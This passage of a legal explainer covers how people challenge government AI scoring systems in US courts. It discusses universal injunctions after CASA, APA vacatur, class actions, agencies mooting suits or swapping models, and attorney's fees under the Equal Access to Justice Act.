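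Supporters of the ruling say universal injunctions let challengers avoid class-action requirements and rushed courts into decisions. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that constitutional rights would now mean little for people who had not sued.

The ruling could matter a lot in AI cases, because an agency can often exclude one person from a model. If Social Security stopped scoring Pratt's file, she would have complete relief even if the agency kept scoring everyone else. A shared database may be harder to divide between plaintiffs and other people. One universal injunction issued since *CASA* stops certain transfers of taxpayer data from the Internal Revenue Service to ICE.

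Courts have issued fewer of these injunctions since the ruling. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with nationwide injunctions between January 20, 2025, and the ruling, but only 16 new ones in the following year. The drop may be partly because the President also issued fewer executive orders. Of the original 34 injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later, including the one protecting foreign students whose records ICE had terminated.

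Sohoni (2026) lists several other routes to broad relief that *CASA* left open, including class actions, suits by states or associations, and universal remedies under the APA.

**Vacatur.** The majority said it was not deciding whether the APA lets a judge vacate a rule for everyone. The government argues that the phrase "set aside" in section 706 of the APA does not give judges that power. The justices had already disagreed about the phrase at the argument in *United States v. Texas*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*. Justice Gorsuch thought it odd that Congress would put a sweeping new remedy in section 706 when another section deals with remedies. Justice Kavanaugh later defended universal vacatur in the truck stop case, *Corner Post*.

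Lower courts have mostly sided with Kavanaugh. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* describes a ruling against a health department program. The ruling relied partly on a First Circuit decision that refused to limit APA relief to an association's identified members. A writer on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, takes a middle position, arguing that *CASA* allows vacatur only where an injured plaintiff needs it for complete relief.

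The Supreme Court may settle the question soon. The Trump administration has asked it to limit judges' power to vacate agency rules, according to Reuters' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges* (2026). In the case, Texas medical providers and others challenged a rule on surprise medical bills, and an appeals court struck down parts of it nationwide. Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026) reports comments from two law professors. Aditya Bamzai said a government win would let agencies keep enforcing a rule against everyone but the plaintiffs, potentially for years. Ronald Levin said that removing an unlawful rule completely is sometimes the only sensible response.

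**Class actions.** A judge can certify a class if it has many members who share a legal question and one order would help them all. An instruction that staff must follow every flag would raise a shared question, but the correctness of each flag would not, because it depends on each person's records.

Justice Samuel Alito warned in *CASA* that class-wide injunctions could have the same effect as universal injunctions if judges certified nationwide classes too easily. But the *CASA* plaintiffs amended their complaint and won a class-wide injunction. In June 2026, the Supreme Court held the birthright citizenship order unconstitutional in another class action, *Trump v. Barbara*.

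Pratt can also cite *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979), in which people whom Social Security said it had overpaid sought a hearing before it recovered the money from their benefits. The Supreme Court held that the Social Security Act allows class actions, including nationwide ones. Each member must still have presented a claim to the agency, so a class could leave out people who accepted the loss of their benefits without responding.

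### Why winning may change little

An agency that loses can often reach the same result lawfully, as the securities regulator did in *Chenery*. Similarly, the D.C. Circuit told the Transportation Security Administration in 2011 to seek public comment on its airport scanners. The agency did not propose a rule until 2013, and the final rule, issued in March 2016 after another lawsuit over the delay, kept the scanners.

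The agency might also replace the model. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system for home care in 2019, after the lawsuit over its first algorithm. A judgment about one tool may not cover its replacement, which could make new mistakes that someone would have to prove. Plaintiffs can reduce this risk by asking the court to forbid a practice, such as stopping benefits because of an unexplained score, rather than the use of a named product. The order must still describe the forbidden conduct clearly enough for officials to follow it.

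Finally, an agency can end a program and argue that the case is moot. The Department of Homeland Security did this with its policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico. After the department ended it in June 2021, the Supreme Court directed the lower courts to vacate an injunction against the policy as moot. The department announced in January 2025 that it was restarting the policy.

*Fikre* makes that tactic harder, because the agency must show that it will not resume the conduct. But some appeals courts are more willing to accept that assurance from a government body than from a private defendant, according to the Congressional Research Service. Plaintiffs may also drop their cases once they get what they want. Four of the 34 cases with early nationwide injunctions ended after the government agreed to stop the challenged conduct, but those plaintiffs no longer have an injunction to enforce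 if the conduct resumes.

Homeland Security adopted a nationwide version of expedited removal in 2019, rescinded it in 2022 and revived it in 2025. In *Make the Road*, the government argued that the 60-day deadline to challenge the procedures had passed years earlier. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the 2025 directive was a new action with its own deadline. By that reasoning, an agency that revives an abandoned AI model under a new directive could face a new lawsuit.

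### Time, cost and lawyers' fees

The technology researchers waited about four months for interim relief. The humanities plaintiffs won a final judgment after about a year, and the expedited removal case took 17 months to reach an appeals court ruling on a temporary stay. Pratt may wait 11 months for an agency hearing before she can sue.

A federal district court charges $405 to open a case, but a judge can waive the fee for someone who cannot afford it. Lawyers and experts cost far more. Under the Equal Access to Justice Act (EAJA), a court can order the government to pay for them when a plaintiff wins. An individual qualifies if her net worth was no more than $2 million when she sued. Most organizations qualify if they have a net worth of no more than $7 million and no more than 500 employees, though charities are exempt from the net worth limit. The winner must apply within 30 days of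 the final judgment.

The Equal Access to Justice Act (EAJA) sets a basic rate of $125 an hour, which courts can raise for inflation to roughly $250. If Pratt's lawyer spent 35 hours on her court case, the award might be $8,750. The lawyer could also ask the judge for up to 25 percent of her back benefits, or $5,000 if she recovered $20,000. If the lawyer receives both payments for the same work, the lawyer must give Pratt the smaller one. The EAJA award belongs to Pratt, so the government can deduct certain debts she owes it before paying the award.

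A class action over a model is harder to finance. Lawyers who worked 2,000 hours at $250 an hour would receive $500,000, which may be well below their normal fees. But the Equal Access to Justice Act also covers reasonable expert fees and the cost of any study or test that the court finds necessary to prepare the case, which could include an analysis of the model's errors.

The government can avoid paying by showing that its position was "substantially justified", meaning that a reasonable person could have thought it correct. The judge looks at the agency's original conduct as well as its arguments in court. An agency could argue that the law on AI was too unsettled for anyone to be sure what it required. That argument would be weaker if the agency had ignored an established duty, such as the duty to give Pratt understandable reasons.

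A plaintiff must also have won in the legal sense. Pratt would meet this requirement if a judge reversed the decision and sent her case back, even if the agency had not yet restored her benefit. But in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), the Supreme Court held under other fee statutes that plaintiffs do not win merely because their lawsuit prompts the defendant to change its conduct. Courts have applied that rule to EAJA.

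*Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) further limited the recovery of attorney's fees. Virginia drivers had won a preliminary injunction against a law that suspended their licenses over unpaid court fines, and the state then repealed the law. The Supreme Court held that the drivers could not recover fees under the federal civil-rights statute because no court had given them lasting relief. The government can make the same argument under the Equal Access to Justice Act (EAJA), so plaintiffs may have to pay their own lawyers if an agency withdraws a model after a preliminary ruling.
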